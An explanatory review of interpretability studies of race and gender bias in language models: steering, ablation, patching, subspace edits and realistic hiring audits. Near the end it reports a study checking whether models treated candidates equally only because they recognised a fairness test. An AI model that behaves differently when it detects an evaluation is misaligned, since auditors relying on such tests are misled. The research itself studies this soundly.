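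Adding a natural difference can still activate a dormant pathway in a nonlinear network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a constructed network that separates two classes, A and B, with states of four numbers. Adding the average difference between the classes at strength 1 to a B state, (0, 0, 1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). One unit in the network computes h_1 + h_2 − h_3 − h_4 and passes on only positive values. It is inactive for all natural states of either class, but it produces 0.5 for the altered state, and this alone makes the network output A.

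The risk is probably greater at strength 40. In the simplest three-number mortgage model, Greg is (1, 1, 1) and Jamal is (1, −1, 1), where the second number is the group marker and only creditworthiness affects the decision. Suppose we add a component that subtracts 4 from creditworthiness when the group marker falls below −10. Neither applicant triggers it, so the model still approves both. Each unit of steering towards Jamal lowers Greg's marker by 2. At strength 5 the marker is −9 and the decision doesn't change. At strength 10 it is −19, which triggers the component, and the model denies Greg. Steering has flipped the decision even though the model doesn't normally use race and contains nothing that suppresses its influence.

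This is also a problem for claims about how easily someone could exploit the hidden difference. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that steering almost always produces a hidden state that no prompt can reach exactly. A prompt might still produce a state close enough to have the same effect, but someone who can only write the application may be unable to reproduce what steering does.

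In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing the effect of such interventions with the effect of copying the whole natural state. They found that trained directions often have larger effects than this reference, largely because the training rewards larger effects. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. Tripathy and Buckmann did not train the mortgage vector to change decisions, but they did multiply it by up to 40. The natural reference for this vector is the name swap, whose average effect is close to zero.

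A stronger test of suppression would use a push of natural size and measure the margin instead of counting flips. Suppose that adding one unit of the difference vector at layer 20 lowered the average margin by 0.1, enough to reduce an applicant's chance of approval from 50% to 47.5%. If changing the name itself lowered the margin by no more than 0.02 in the paired audit, other effects of the name would have to be cancelling most of that 0.1, which would be good evidence of suppression. If one unit had no measurable effect at the sensitive layers, steering would give no reason to think there was anything to suppress there.

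## Removing or swapping the group signal

Steering shows what a model would do if its hidden states differed more between groups. To test whether the model relies on the existing difference, an experimenter can delete it from the hidden states (ablation) or replace it with the corresponding values from another prompt (patching).

Deleting a group signal is easiest to interpret in a biased model, where the gap between groups should shrink if the model uses the signal. A model with output parity has no such gap. If its decisions stay equal after the deletion, the model may never have used the signal, or the edit may have removed both a bias and the correction that cancelled it. If a gap appears, something that depended on the signal may have been keeping the decisions equal, or the edit may simply have damaged the model.

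### Deleting a direction

The simplest ablation removes whatever a hidden state contains along one direction. If v is a vector of length 1, the edited state is

h′ = h − (h · v) v

The dot product h · v measures how far the state h extends along v. Subtracting that amount of v leaves a state perpendicular to v. For example, if v is (1, 0), the state (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

Bouchouchi and colleagues deleted the gender direction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this way, at every layer and every token. They then measured how differently the model treated the 14 professions:

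polarisation = average over professions of |bias(e) − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

Here bias(e) is the output score for one profession, and μ is the average score across all of them. Subtracting μ removes any general tendency to write about men from the measure. Polarisation fell from 0.44 to 0.08. If μ were 0 and every completion were gendered, this would be like the gender split in a typical profession going from 72–28 to 54–46.

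This is evidence that the model uses the gender direction, but its outputs were strongly biased before the edit, so the result doesn't show whether a model that treats groups equally would use it too. Bouchouchi and colleagues also used fine-tuning to make a less biased version of the model, then brought the stereotypes back by prompting it for 1950s-style descriptions. Deleting the direction cut polarisation under that prompt from 0.39 to 0.11. They do not report the same test on the fine-tuned model with ordinary prompts, which would be much closer to the mortgage study.

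The edit may also have been too broad. The direction comes from pairs such as "she" and "he", and the researchers deleted it both while the model was reading and while it was writing. This could have made it harder for the model to choose any gendered word, regardless of how it had linked the profession to a gender. Asking the edited model to continue a sentence about "my sister" would show whether it could still write "she". Garbled text without gendered words would also lower the score, and the researchers describe no control in which they delete a random direction.

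In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) asked instruction-tuned models to recommend five films after a conversation containing indirect cues to the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa. In Qwen3-8B, editing the race direction lowered the share of films associated with the cued race by 12.8 percentage points in conversations that also contained age cues. Editing a random direction as a control changed the share by 0.1 points. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most 2.8 points across the models, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop in race-associated films.

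However, the strongest edit did more than delete the direction. Yan and colleagues multiplied the subtracted part by a factor α:

h′ = h − α (h · v) v

At α = 1, the edit exactly deletes the state's component along v. The 12.8-point fall came at α = 5, which multiplies that component by −4, so the edit is partly steering the state in the opposite direction. The effect grew with α and was smaller with exact deletion.

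Some edits also affected more than one attribute. In one test on Qwen3-8B, race- and age-associated recommendations fell together. In Mistral-7B, however, editing the gender direction lowered gender-associated recommendations by 16.9 points and left race-associated ones almost unchanged. Like the profession prompts, these conversations mostly produced biased outputs even before the edits.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* reports an ablation that removed a gender direction from the image patches at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct. The model's choices between "male" and "female" shifted as predicted for four occupations. The gender association in the middle layers was therefore still affecting the answers, even though the female part of it weakens in later layers.

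### FairGap: closer hidden states, less similar recommendations

Lu and colleagues also deleted a gender direction, but the gap between the model's outputs grew. They chose the five layers where the average states for "The user is a woman" and "The user is a man" differed most. At each of these layers, they removed the direction of that difference while the model was reading the prompt, but not while it was writing its recommendations. They measured the effect in three settings:

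| Model and data | Internal shift before | Internal shift after | Output shift before | Output shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.00324 | 0.00194 | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.00683 | 0.00092 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.00108 | 0.00014 | 0.359 | 0.764 |

In Qwen3-32B, Lu and colleagues found that the internal shift fell by a factor of 7.8, while the output shift more than doubled. The internal shift fell largely because the edit deletes the average difference between two sets of states, which brings them closer together. The fall confirms that the edit took effect, but the model may still have some information about gender.

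The rise in the output shift would be expected under suppression if the deleted direction had been feeding a process that kept the recommendations similar. It would also be expected if the edit damaged the model. If the model's choice of titles became erratic, the small differences that remain between the two prompts could produce quite different lists. Lu and colleagues suggest that the edit destabilises the model's recommendations. They report neither a random-direction control nor the quality of the recommendations after the edit.

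The output shift measures only how much two lists differ, so it cannot separate these explanations. If the edit disabled a correction, the new differences should follow stereotypes, such as more romances for women and more war films for men. Damage to the model should produce differences with no consistent theme and make the lists more sensitive to neutral edits to the prompt.

### Swapping identities

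Patching avoids one problem with deletion, because the inserted values come from a real prompt and so have a natural size. The broadest swap changes the prompt itself. Robbani replaced the whole demographic description in survey questions and measured how much closer Mistral-7B's prediction came to the real answers of the new group, B:

shift = W(prediction for A, real answers of B) − W(prediction for B, real answers of B)

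W is the Wasserstein distance. The average shift was about 0.004, less than 2% of the total prediction error of about 0.37. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the figure was 3.9%.

This measure has a sign, so movements away from group B's real answers cancel movements towards them. A model could change its answers considerably in unhelpful directions and still score close to zero. However, Robbani describes the predictions as nearly the same for every group. In one example, the real gap between younger and older respondents was 11 points, but the predicted gap was 1.7 points.

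Robbani then patched the model by copying the outputs of all 32 attention heads in one layer, at a token of the demographic description, from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. Each of the six attribute combinations had 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair.

The clearest effect was for race and ideology at layer 11, where the patch moved predictions towards the other group's real answers by 42% as much as changing the whole description did. Robbani tried all 4,096 ways of reversing the signs of the 12 pairs' effects, and about eight gave an average at least as large as the real one (p = 0.002). Robbani had chosen layer 11 before running the test on all six combinations. In a search over all 32 layers, corrected for the number of layers tried, the result for race and ideology was no longer significant (p = 0.066).

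For race and ideology, the model's internal distances were also among the least faithful to the survey distances, with a correlation of 0.30. The correlation was 0.63 for age and party, where the evidence of a causal effect was weaker (p = 0.022). So, at least in these six cases, the accuracy of the model's internal map of the groups is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. For race and religion, patching only the head whose map was generally accurate pushed predictions the wrong way in all 12 pairs.

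In the mortgage study, copying everything that differs between Jamal's prompt and Greg's would only repeat the paired audit, so patching can reveal suppression only if it copies some but not all of what the name changes.

For example, in the three-number model with a bias and a matching correction, suppose an experimenter copies only the first component's output for Jamal, which subtracts 2 from creditworthiness, into Greg's run. Greg's state becomes (−1, 1, 1). His group marker is still 1, so the correction does not activate and the margin drops from 2 to −2, an effect that swapping only the name would not reveal.

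### Race subspaces in admissions and hiring

Targeting a single direction may not be enough if race is spread across many. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for a subspace, meaning a set of directions. They gave Gemma 2B Instruct the qualifications of fictitious university and job applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. The model admitted 62% of university applicants with White names and 49.75% of those with Black names.

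They used a method called distributed alignment search, which learns where to swap part of the hidden state between two applicants:

h′_t = P⊥ h_t + P h_s

P keeps the part of a state that lies inside the subspace, and P⊥ keeps the rest. The edited state therefore combines the "race" part of applicant s's state with the rest of applicant t's. Training adjusts the subspace until this swap leads to the same decision as giving t the name of s in the prompt. Because the two applicants' qualifications could differ, the subspace had to capture the effect of the name but not s's grades.

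The best subspaces had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. Swapping them at the last token of the prompt reproduced the effect of a name change in up to 85% of test cases for admissions and 84% for hiring. Nguyen and Tan balanced the cases so that guessing would score about 50%.

They then tried to reduce the bias by deleting the part of the state inside the subspace or by replacing it with its average across applicants. To compute the bias score, they took the standard deviation of the model's four decisions (1 for accept, 0 for reject) about the same qualifications under names from the four groups. They then averaged this over applicants and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if race never changes the decision and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. The table gives the results for admissions.

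| Edit | Bias score | Asian accepted | Black accepted | Latino accepted | White accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 58.00% | 49.75% | 51.75% | 62.00% |
| Average the race subspace | 5.75 | 59.50% | 62.75% | 61.75% | 57.50% |
| Delete the race subspace | 2.60 | 61.25% | 63.75% | 64.50% | 62.25% |
| Average the whole state | 11.94 | 56.50% | 48.00% | 52.50% | 61.25% |
| Delete a random subspace of the same size | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

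The last row has a perfect bias score because the edit broke the model, which then rejected everyone. In hiring, deleting the race subspace had the same result, while averaging it lowered the bias score from 8.55 to 5.31.

Deletion is riskier than averaging because it sets the value to zero, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. Suppose that states for White names extend 50 units along some direction and states for Black names extend 51. Deletion moves them by 50 and 51 units to remove a difference of 1, whereas averaging sets both to 50.5 and moves each by only half a unit. Averaging would therefore be better for Gemma's mortgage decisions, where the groups' states differ by about 1%.

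Averaging the whole state left most of the bias in place, which is puzzling because that edit also averages the race subspace. The name evidently affected the decision by another route, probably because later layers can still read it from earlier tokens. It is unclear why this route mattered less when only the subspace was averaged.

The subspace found for admissions transferred poorly to other prompts. Averaging it in the hiring task lowered the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67, but deleting a random subspace also lowered it, to 3.95, without making the model reject everyone. Much of the improvement may therefore have been unrelated to race. When the researchers presented the admissions applications as bulleted lists, averaging the subspace cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the subspace worked only about as well as averaging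 the whole state. In LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, the same method reduced bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring, and its subspace did not transfer usefully.

The method is also hard to apply to a model with output parity, because it learns from pairs where changing the name changes the decision. The mortgage audit produced only 22 such pairs out of 1,500. Training on changes in the decision margin might be possible, but those changes would also be small.

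### When removal changes nothing

If the mortgage decisions stay equal after an experimenter removes the racial difference vector from Gemma, the model might still contain information about race that the edit missed. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) tested several ways of removing gender from word vectors. After two methods designed to remove linear information, a linear classifier could identify a word's gender association with only 54% to 55% accuracy, but a non-linear classifier still reached 92.5% to 94.4%.

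A model's internal states can carry information about group membership even when both groups have the same average state. Suppose each state is a pair of numbers, and one group's states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) while the other's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), in equal numbers. Both groups average (0, 0), so there is no difference vector to remove, and no straight line separates them. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. A language model's layers are non-linear, so they could use this kind of information.

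The model might also hold several copies of the same information. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) examined the 100 features most associated with stereotypes in each of three places: the word embeddings, the attention heads and the feed-forward outputs. Setting any one feature to zero reduced the likelihood of stereotyped sentences by at most 2.38%, and the average effects were between 0.01% and 0.03%. The researchers attribute these small effects to redundancy, but features the model never uses would give the same result. Removing many features at once would help distinguish these explanations. Robbani's patches have a similar limitation, because each changed a single layer and left the group information in the others.

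### The experiment missing from the mortgage study

Tripathy and Buckmann leave the mechanism behind Gemma's supposed fail-safe to future work. Their experiments add group information to the hidden states but do not remove it or disable any part of the model. If a component suppresses the influence of race, disabling it should make a racial gap appear.

*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) identifies attention heads that respond to gender cues in machine translation, then disables them in increasing numbers. It measures the probabilities of masculine and feminine articles, such as the Italian "il" and "la", at the point where the model must choose a gender. As a control, it disables the same number of randomly chosen heads.

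For the mortgage decisions, an experimenter could first measure how the output of each attention head and feed-forward step differs between the two names, and whether that difference raises or lowers the margin for Black applicants. Components that oppose the combined effect of the others would be candidates for suppression. The experimenter could then replace a candidate's output with its average for the two applicants in each pair, so the output still depends on their finances but no longer on their names.

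In the three-number model, doing this to the correcting component would give both applicants a correction of 1. Greg would end at (2, 1, 1) with a margin of about 2.83, and Jamal at (0, −1, 1) with a margin of 0. Gemma's gap would presumably be far smaller, so the experiment should measure margins across all 1,500 pairs instead of counting changed letters.

A gap would not prove suppression, because many components may respond slightly to any name, with effects that happen to cancel out, and disabling one would upset that balance. The experimenter should therefore repeat the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group and with other components from the same layers. If these also produce gaps of similar size, the original result has little to do with race. The margin should also still rise with credit scores. If it doesn't, the edit has damaged the model's ability to assess applicants.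 Finding no gap would be inconclusive if several components contribute to suppression, so the experimenter should also disable them in growing numbers, as in the translation study.

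## Models before and after tuning

Tripathy and Buckmann attribute Gemma's equal treatment of mortgage applicants to instruction tuning. To test this, they would need to compare it with the base model's treatment of the same applicants, but the base model approves all of them. They suggest that it scores A, the answer for approval, above B regardless of the application because A is more common in the pretraining data.

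The base model's decisions therefore contain no racial gap for tuning to remove. Tuning demonstrably led the model to distinguish good credit from bad.

The base model's margins could still differ by race even though its letters do not. Suppose that its margin is the sum of a fixed preference for the letter A, an effect of the finances and an effect of the name:

M = c + f(finances) + g(name)

The two applicants in a pair share c and f, so both cancel when we subtract one margin from the other. If Greg's margin is 6.5 and Jamal's is 6.1, the model approves both, but the change of name shifts the margin by 0.4. Tripathy and Buckmann do not report the base model's margins. They could also try to get meaningful decisions from the base model, for example by swapping the letters so that A means denial, or by starting the prompt with a few sensibly decided applications.

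If the base model had a gap in its margins, and tuning closed it without shrinking the difference vector relative to the hidden states, then tuning changed how the model responds to the name. It might have added a process that cancels the name's effect, which would be suppression, or weakened the connections that produced the effect, leaving nothing to cancel. If the base model had no gap, there would be little reason to think tuning suppressed one. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that the role of tuning, as opposed to properties of the base model, remains unclear.

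### Fine-tuning against gender bias

The clearest before-and-after measurements come from Bouchouchi and colleagues, who fine-tuned three chat models to reduce gender bias. They assembled more than 12,000 examples from five datasets commonly used to evaluate bias, including BBQ. They trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small matrices that adjust their output.

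In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the output score for "electrician" went from −0.90 to −0.17 after tuning. Each profession had 60 completions, so the surplus of male over female completions fell from 54 to about 10. Scores for the diseases, a control topic, did not change meaningfully. The model's score on the knowledge test MMLU changed only slightly, from 0.501 to 0.506, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the smaller surplus. The tuning worked less well on Mistral-7B.

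A score of −0.17 could describe two quite different models, because the formula includes neutral completions in its denominator. If every completion mentions a gender, about 58% are male and 42% female, so the model has mostly stopped linking electricians with men. But the score is also −0.17 if 81% of completions are neutral and 95% of the rest are male. That model rarely uses gendered words, but is still strongly stereotyped when it does. Neutral completions became more common overall, which probably explains some of the fall.

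Inside the models, Bouchouchi and colleagues measured how widely the professions were spread along the gender direction, relative to the size of the hidden states:

internal polarisation = standard deviation of s_l(e) across professions / average length of h_l

Here s_l(e) is a profession's internal gender score at layer l. Dividing by length avoids the scale problem that affects the raw distances in the mortgage study. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the calculation along 200 random directions. In Llama, fine-tuning reduced the polarisation of professions and sports, but polarisation stayed above the range containing 95% of the random results.

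Fine-tuning reduced both encoded and expressed bias, despite the paper's title, but expressed bias fell much more. The professions also kept their order in the internal scores. After fine-tuning, these scores correlated with the model's outputs from before fine-tuning about as strongly as the original internal scores had.

This pattern could come from a process that cancels the gender signal, or from a general tendency to write "they", which would leave the association in place without counteracting it. Comparing the ratio of male to female completions before and after training, excluding neutral ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

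All three models were still strongly stereotyped after their developers had instruction-tuned them. The experiment therefore shows what targeted training can do, which may differ from the effect of ordinary instruction tuning.

### Patterns already present in base models

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* reports that the late weakening of female associations in images of workers also occurs in the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, based on 25 images per occupation. In both the base and tuned versions, the female leaning peaked around layer 16 and then declined, though less steeply in the base model. The researchers conclude that pretraining created the asymmetry and tuning strengthened it.

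The comparison covers only one pair of models. It measures internal scores but not answers, so we don't know whether the steeper decline affected the model's answers. If it did, it probably made them less equal, because the tuned models already call most of these workers male. So even if tuning strengthens the decline, this is a poor example of training that makes a model fairer.

Base models can also neglect race in their outputs. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026), eight models predicted how Americans with particular characteristics would answer survey questions. When a prompt gave two characteristics, such as Black and Republican, the predictions usually reflected only one.

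They worked out which one by comparing errors. If a model makes nearly the same mistake about Black Republicans as about Republicans in general, it has probably ignored "Black". They then checked which characteristic matters more in reality, meaning which group's answers differ more from those of the whole population. For each characteristic, they calculated

retention gap = % of cases where the model keeps it − % of cases where it matters more in reality

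If race matters more than the other characteristic in 60% of cases but the model keeps race in 49.2%, the gap is −10.8 points.

To find out whether tuning was responsible, Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested Llama-3.1-8B in three conditions. They gave the base model an unfinished database of survey records to complete, with two finished records about weather forecasts and commuting to show the format. They gave the tuned model the same document, so any difference between the two models would come from the weights. Then they gave the tuned model the task in its usual chat format, to measure the effect of the format alone.

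| Llama-3.1-8B, percentage points | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| Retention gap in the base model | −10.8 | −5.3 |
| Change from tuning the weights | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Change from using the chat format | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Smallest change from tuning that the test could reliably detect | 5.9 | 2.7 |

Tuning does not account for most of the neglect of race and religion in this model. A moderate effect remains possible, since the 95% interval for the change in race runs from −3.5 to +4.7 points. Mistral-7B also had negative gaps before tuning (−7.3 for race and −3.6 for religion) that changed only slightly afterwards, but that comparison used two of the 15 surveys. For religion, the comparison could reliably detect only changes of at least 5.3 points, so it might have missed a change that closed the whole gap.

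A negative retention gap can arise without any process directed against race. A model that chose at random which characteristic to keep would keep race half the time, so its gap would be −10 points if race mattered more in 60% of cases. The eight models were close to random, with choices that matched reality only 3 to 7 points more often than chance. There may still be some tilt against race. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared how much each characteristic affected the predictions, without using the real answers, race had the larger effect in only 39% of comparisons, but that figure describes tuned models.

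The base Llama model did respond to demographics, and its predictions differed more between groups than the groups' real answers do. It neglected race when race competed with another characteristic. The study did not examine hidden states, so it is unclear whether the model failed to encode race in these combinations or encoded it without using it. The second possibility is plausible because Robbani found something similar in the base version of Mistral-7B.

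This makes a simpler explanation of the mortgage results more credible. Even without fairness training, a name may have little effect once the prompt also contains a credit score, an income and a loan amount. As with Robbani's study, though, predicting survey answers is only loosely comparable to lending.

### Does tuning make models less aware of race?

Tripathy and Buckmann believe that tuning leaves information about race in place but limits its influence. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue instead that tuning can make a model less likely to represent race, and that this makes its outputs more biased.

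One test uses the words "black" and "white", which can each refer to a colour or a race. The implicit version lists two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and has the model write "black" or "white" after each. The explicit version has the model rate how much it agrees that one of the colours is more related to one of the objects. In Llama 3 70B, tuning cut agreement with anti-Black associations in the explicit version from 49.6% to 8.1%. In the implicit version, however, the share of answers that paired "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would show no preference.

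Telling the tuned model to treat the words purely as colours hardly changed this result (93.6%). Replacing the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake lowered it to 38.5%. The tuned model therefore seems to treat the ambiguous words as colours, and some of the increase may reflect an association between the colour black and unpleasant things. Sun and colleagues count such answers as racial bias because a reader could plausibly interpret them that way.

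They examined hidden states in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They asked the model whether the word "something" refers to race or colour, but replaced the hidden state of "something" with the state of "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt. They then measured how the replacement changed the probability of each answer:

race-blind score = change in P(color) − change in P(race)

The score is an average over the layers from which the state was copied. It is positive if the copied state pushes the answer towards colour and negative if towards race.

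| Source of the copied state | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" with no clarification | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Racially associated names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

After tuning, the model interpreted the ambiguous words more as colours, but it interpreted names more as indicators of race. The paper's main finding therefore doesn't apply to audits that use names.

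The base model is probably bad at answering the multiple-choice question, so its answers reveal little about the copied states. Its scores were the same whether or not the prompt described the words as colours, and nearly the same for names, yet it is unlikely to represent DeShawn and the colour black so similarly. Each model interprets its own hidden states in this test, and tuning may have changed that interpretation more than the states. Training the same kind of probe on both models would be a fairer comparison.

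A second method, in which the models describe their hidden states in free text, has a similar weakness. The tuned model gave 74% fewer race-related descriptions than the base model for implicit prompts, but also 60% fewer for explicit prompts, where Sun and colleagues consider the racial meaning clear, so tuning may simply have made the model less likely to mention race.

Changing the hidden states provides better evidence. Sun and colleagues inserted the states of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the implicit prompts. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, this lowered the share of biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. Insertion worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. This model's answers therefore depend on the states of these words, and seem to be less biased when those states carry a racial meaning. Inserting states from a phrase about colours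 would be a useful control, and should leave the bias in place.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" clearly refer to race. Biased answers fell to about 42% when they trained only the early layers and 59% when they trained only the late ones. This result is harder to interpret because the example answers also discussed racial disparities. The model may have learned to respond cautiously to the two words, regardless of what it represented internally.

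Sun and colleagues suggest that representing race activates safeguards that the model learned during tuning. If they are right, a model may need information about race to behave fairly. Deleting a group direction could then make outputs less equal, as may have happened with the FairGap recommendations.

The results for names fit the mortgage audit fairly well, because tuned models appear to connect names with race but do not treat the Black-associated names worse. Still, the score of −0.345 is hard to apply to Greg and Jamal. The word test puts a Black-associated and a White-associated name side by side, which draws attention to the contrast, while a mortgage application contains only one name. The model also had to choose between "race" and "color", so it might lean towards "race" for almost any name by elimination. The score does not show that the hidden states distinguish Black-associated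 names from White-associated ones.

### Estimates of a user's expertise

A model can recognise a group without rating its members as less competent. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) therefore tested whether a model's internal estimate of a user's expertise depends on the user's race, gender or income. They built an expertise direction by subtracting the average hidden state for sentences by a supposed novice from the average for sentences by a supposed expert. They then gave the model work-related questions that ended with a description such as "I'm a woman, and I'm a developer", and measured how far its hidden state pointed along that direction.

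The output measure was the reading level of the answer, since a model might write more complex text for an expert. Steering along the expertise direction raised the reading level, so the direction can affect the output.

Fuentes and Mueller compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Tuning generally raised the expertise scores but mostly kept the groups in the same order. In one exception, Gemma-2-9B gave users described as White lower scores after tuning than before. The general rise may mean little, because tuning may have increased the length of the hidden states and the researchers did not divide the scores by that length.

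Reading levels were fairly stable across race and gender both before and after tuning. As in the mortgage study, the base models showed no clear racial gap in their outputs for tuning to remove. After tuning, however, the models began giving simpler answers to users who described themselves as low-income. Tuning also widened the gaps by age and education, where simpler answers may be appropriate. It may have taught the models to adapt to what a user is likely to know, and the models may use income as a clue to this.

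The evidence of hidden bias by race or gender is weaker than Fuentes and Mueller's conclusions suggest. They describe racial differences in expertise scores in their discussion, but report no significant differences by race or gender in the caption to their main results. In a separate hiring test with 111 résumés, neither hiring rates nor expertise scores differed significantly between groups. Average expertise scores in Gemma-2-9B ranged only from 67.0 to 67.3 across the four combinations of race and gender.

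Among these studies, only Bouchouchi and colleagues observed a large fall in biased outputs and tracked the corresponding associations inside the same model.

| Study | Attribute | Change inside the model | Change in the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Race, through names | Not reported for the base model | From approving everyone to nearly equal approval rates that depend on credit |
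| Bouchouchi and colleagues (extra fine-tuning) | Gender stereotypes | Polarisation fell but stayed above the random baseline | "Electrician" went from −0.90 to −0.17 |
| *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* | Gender, in images | Late loss of female associations became stronger | Not compared |
| Rennard and Xypolopoulos | Race and religion | Not measured | Almost no change in how often Llama neglected either |
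| Sun and colleagues | Race | In the 8B model, ambiguous words read more as colours and names more as race | In the 70B model, explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose |
| Fuentes and Mueller | Race, gender and income | Expertise scores rose, but the order of groups mostly stayed the same | Little change by race or gender, and a new gap by income |

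## Whether equal treatment survives new prompts, new tasks and further training

A model can pass a paired audit and still treat groups unequally when given a longer prompt or a different task. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this in hiring with several models, including Gemma-3-12B-IT, the main model in the mortgage study. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, signalled race and gender through names and pronouns, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results are averages over the four.

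With short prompts, racial gaps in interview rates were below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. The other three open-weight models also developed gaps, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. All these gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

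The effect of one detail depended on the others. When the commercial models had to give reasons before answering, the Meta description no longer produced a measurable gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this last test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

### Why the gaps appeared

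One reason may be that the short prompts left few borderline candidates. The open-weight models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates under those prompts, so a small push from a name could rarely change the answer. If a name shifts every candidate's margin by a fixed amount g, and the margins follow a bell-shaped (logistic) curve, the gap is roughly

gap ≈ g × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of candidates accepted and g is measured relative to the spread of the margins. The table shows how much the gap should grow from the change in p alone.

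| Model | Accepted, short prompt | Accepted, realistic prompt | Expected growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9% | 39.7% | 2.1 times |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95.2% | 79.6% | 3.6 times |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92.8% | 83.1% | 2.1 times |
| Gemma-3 12B | 85.6% | 53.5% | 2.0 times |

Mistral's gap grew more than fivefold, so the added context probably also strengthened the effect of the name. The mortgage audit is less prone to this problem because Gemma approved about 27% of applicants.

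Meta's careers page mentions people from all backgrounds, which might have led the models to favour minority candidates. But the gaps in the commercial models stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase about diversity. The instructions not to discriminate could also have led the models to overcompensate, but they can't be the whole explanation, since the short prompts contained them too.

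Such instructions work well in other settings. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* reproduces the abstract of an audit in which models recommended more denials for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap.

The hiring results also complicate the idea that Gemma has a hidden bias against Black applicants. In the mortgage study, pushing the model's internal state strongly towards its average for Black names turned approvals into denials, yet realistic hiring prompts led the same model to favour Black candidates. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar preference from tests of seven models on résumés from the same hiring study. In Gemma 3 12B, changing the name to one associated with African Americans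 raised the interview rate by 3.3 points. The reported race and gender effects across the models ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 points, all in favour of Black or female candidates. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers reported only statistically significant effects and stopped some tests early when the evidence looked strong.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the wording of the job advert. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave six small models candidate profiles that stated race outright. Inclusive wording raised the scores of non-White candidates, while wording that stressed "cultural fit" lowered them. The models were rating how well a job suited a candidate, so a low score might partly reflect a prediction that the employer would be unwelcoming. A recruiter who used the score to decide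 whom to contact would still exclude those candidates.

Newer models may treat groups more equally. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant demographic gaps in five current models, and checked whether this equal treatment occurred only because the models detected the test. When several candidates had identical applications, the models described the task as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time without being offered that answer. When the applications varied in quality, they did so 2% of the time, but there was still no detectable racial gap in the rankings. Test detection is therefore unlikely to explain the equal treatment in that study. However, the study used minimal prompts, so it does not show how these models would respond to the company details that produced gaps in 2025.

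### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks closed most of the gaps by editing hidden states. They computed difference vectors for race and gender from a separate set of synthetic prompts. They then divided each entry by its usual variation and scaled each vector to length 1. With the resulting directions u_race and u_gender, the edit is

h′ = h − Σ_d (h · u_d − b_d) u_d

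where d stands for race or gender, and b_d is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u_d. If the two directions are perpendicular, every candidate ends up at the midpoint on both. The researchers applied this edit at every layer and token.

The gaps fell to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni network, such as Howard University's or Georgetown's. The directions came from different prompts with different cues, so they probably capture something about race that names and colleges share.

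This is good evidence that the models use encoded information about race and gender in realistic hiring prompts. But the added context may have created the effect, so the evidence does not show that the models suppress that information in short prompts.

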